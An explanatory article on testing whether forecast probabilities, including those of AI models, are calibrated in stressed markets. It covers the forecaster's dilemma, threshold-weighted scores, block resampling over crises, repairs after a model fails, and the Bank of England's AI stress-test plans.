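People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster by asking who predicted it, which rewards anyone who always predicts one. Suppose the market falls in 30% of stressed weeks. If we score only the weeks when it falls, a forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who always says 30% gets 0.49. Over all the stressed weeks, the first forecaster scores 0.70 and the second 0.21.

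*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the problem also affects forecasts of quantities. In its simulation, three forecasters predict a random number that is partly predictable. The first knows everything predictable about it. The second knows only its long-run distribution. The third, the "extremist", knows as much as the first but adds 2.5 times the outcome's standard deviation to every forecast.

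| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a well-informed forecaster can then predict the extremes. Crashes are hard to predict, so a test on market crises is especially vulnerable to this reversal.

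Labelling the regime in advance keeps alarmist forecasts from looking better than they are, because the stressed group then includes the weeks when nothing happened, and those weeks lower an alarmist's score. Within each regime, the analyst should group forecasts by their stated probability and compare that probability with how often the event happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses a supermarket example to show why grouping by outcome fails. Every item with no sales on a given day had a forecast above zero, so all of those forecasts look too high.

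#### Threshold-weighted scores

For quantities, one can also keep all the cases and give more weight to the part of the range that matters:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The score stays proper because the weight w(x) depends on the threshold x and not on the outcome y. Setting w to 1 above some level r and to 0 below it focuses the score on high values.

Suppose a hospital has 500 beds. Each week there is a 10% chance of 800 patients, and otherwise there are 200. An honest forecaster states exactly that, while an alarmist always forecasts 800. With r = 500, only the thresholds between 500 and 800 affect the scores:

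| | Ordinary week | Surge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 300 × 0.1² = 3 | 300 × 0.9² = 243 | 27 |
| Alarmist | 300 × 1² = 300 | 0 | 270 |

The alarmist scores best if we look only at the surges, but its average penalty is ten times as high. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist also ranks last on the weighted score.

Weighting high values doesn't stop one absurd forecast from dominating the average, as may have happened with measles. To prevent that, w must also return to 0 above some number of patients. If that number is 2,000, no single forecast can have a penalty above 1,500. The score then treats a forecast of 2,000 and one of a million alike, so the analyst should report it alongside the ordinary CRPS.

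Threshold weighting doesn't make a small sample more informative. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, significance tests using weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the worse forecaster than tests using ordinary scores. In some settings, tests using the ordinary log score did much better.

### Fixing the analysis and the pass mark

The plan should also state how the analyst will handle missing answers and calculate uncertainty, and what result counts as a pass. Mohanty's study shows how hard it is to rule out later choices. Mohanty stored the plan with a digital fingerprint, which reveals any later change to the file but not when it was written. Posting the plan publicly with an independent timestamp would have been stronger evidence of its date. Mohanty also already knew from a separate project how the S&P 500 fund had performed in the test period. After the first run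 on the 2022 headlines produced too few usable answers, Mohanty, who had by then seen the market result, reran 16 that the length limit had cut off. The rules allowed the rerun, and the paper discloses all of this.

The pass mark should follow from the use. If the true risk in stressed weeks is about 30%, forecasts more than 10 points too low would fall below the bank's 20% cutoff. The bank could therefore apply the following rule to the stressed weeks:

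- The model passes if the whole 95% interval for the average gap between observed frequency and forecast lies between −10 and +10 points.
- It fails if part of the interval lies outside those limits and the interval excludes zero.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

Without the last option, a small sample would let almost any model pass, because a test with few crises rarely finds a significant error.

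### An example with 460 weeks

Suppose the bank's test covers 400 calm weeks and 60 stressed weeks, with the following invented results. The standard error of a frequency p in n independent weeks is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| | Calm | Stressed | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 400 | 60 | 460 |
| Average forecast | 5% | 18% | 6.7% |
| Weeks with a fall | 20 (5%) | 18 (30%) | 38 (8.3%) |
| Gap | 0 points | 12 points | 1.6 points |
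| Standard error, if weeks are independent | 1.1 points | 5.9 points | 1.3 points |

Across all weeks, the gap is small and could easily be due to chance. In the stressed weeks it is 12 points, or about two standard errors, which many analysts would report as a significant failure.

But the 60 weeks come from only six crises of ten weeks each, and weeks in the same crisis tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between two weeks of one crisis is ρ and each crisis lasts m weeks,

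effective number of weeks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.22, the 60 weeks carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error rises to 10.2 points, so the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors.

#### Resampling whole crises

In practice nobody knows ρ, but block resampling estimates the uncertainty without it. Suppose the six crises had 7, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0 weeks with a fall, and the forecasts averaged 18% in each.

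1. Keep the ten weeks of each crisis together as one block, with their forecasts and outcomes.
2. Draw six blocks at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some crises appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the gap over the 60 weeks drawn.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The interval here runs from about −6 to +32 points, so the result is inconclusive because the interval includes zero and extends beyond 10. With only six blocks, the interval is slightly too narrow. Leaving out one crisis at a time is another useful check, which Han and Lin also ran. Without the worst crisis, the gap in this example drops from 12 points to 4.

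Han and Lin used blocks of 20 days, then repeated their analysis with blocks of 10 and 40 days. Blocks should be long enough to cover most of the dependence, because if they are much shorter than a typical crisis, the method again treats related weeks as independent.

#### How many crises would settle it

If the true gap is 12 points, the standard error must be about 4.3 points for the interval to have an 80% chance of excluding zero. That requires about 114 independent weeks, or 34 crises like these, which would take about 37 years to collect at the rate in Han and Lin's data. To pass, a model needs an interval that fits between −10 and +10, which would require about 24 crises even if the estimated gap were exactly zero.

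Collecting more forecasts within the same six crises would hardly help, because under the formula, the effective number cannot exceed 6/ρ, or about 27. Adding more share indices has a similar limit, because they fall together. The bank would learn more from crises with separate causes, such as currency crises in different countries and decades, or from simulations. It could then test whether the model underestimates risk in crises generally, although this is less specific than what the bank wants to know.

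### After a failure

The simplest repair is to correct the forecasts separately in each regime. In the example, multiplying the odds by 1.95 in stressed weeks raises the forecast from 18% to 30%. A single correction for all weeks would raise the calm forecasts from 5% to about 6% and the stressed ones from 18% to about 22%. The overall average would then be right, but the forecasts would be too high in calm weeks and still 8 points too low in stressed ones.

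A correction fitted on six crises is uncertain. Refitting it with one crisis left out gives a corrected forecast between 22% and 36%, depending on the crisis. Still, the bank doesn't need proof of a failure before acting. If every stressed forecast was 18%, the bank never bought insurance and lost 1,800 over the 60 weeks, while insuring every week would have cost 1,200. Raising the forecast to 24%, halfway to the observed frequency, would have changed the decision.

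For quantile forecasts, the equivalent repair is to widen the ranges in stressed periods until they would have contained the intended share of outcomes in earlier crises. In Han and Lin's comparison, the ranges for funds had to be about 60% wider to reach 90% coverage, which suggests how much precision can be lost. Widening also works poorly when the range is in the wrong place.

The bank could also stop using the model whenever the VIX reaches 30 and switch to a baseline or a person. This helps only if the replacement does better in the same weeks, and it may not. In the example, the long-run frequency of 8.3% is 22 points too low under stress, a larger error than the model's 12. The frequency in earlier stressed weeks would be a better substitute, if the bank has records of enough of them. People's ranges also failed in several of the studies described earlier, so a human forecaster should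 take the same test. Because the switch depends on the regime rule, it will come too late for the first week of a crisis.

### What financial supervisors have proposed

UK lawmakers asked for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026, but none of the resulting plans the Bank of England has described would check whether a model's probabilities are calibrated. The House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run tests that prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that neither was then running AI-specific cyber or market stress tests.

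The Bank's deputy governor replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach but agreed that stress tests are valuable. She described work on economic scenarios, on adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets.

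The Bank of England's page on its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the 2026 round, and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports the plans for 2027. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Bank was considering a test of the whole financial system.

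| Exercise | Status | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test, 2026 | Running, with findings due in summer 2027 | The effects of a failure at a cloud company or other supplier |
| Operational test, 2027 | Planned | How firms cope with and recover from disruption involving the most capable AI models |
| Next system-wide scenario | AI turmoil is one option, with no decision yet | How a shock spreads between banks, investors and markets |
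| Simulated trading agents | Research with other countries' authorities | When AI agents trade alike and make a crisis worse |

These exercises mostly ask whether firms and markets could withstand an AI-related shock. The trading simulations are the most relevant here, because agents that share a forecasting error may all sell at once. But similar trading doesn't show that the agents' probabilities are wrong, and agents with badly calibrated forecasts could still trade differently.

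Supervisors could ask for a calibration test without writing new rules. Breeden points out that the Bank's 2023 principles for managing the risks of banks' models apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI. According to her letter, the Bank's supervisors also discussed independent validation and continued monitoring with banks' risk officers. A bank that uses a language model's probabilities to set loss limits could report their calibration in calm and stressed markets as part of that validation, along with the number of separate crises the result is based on.
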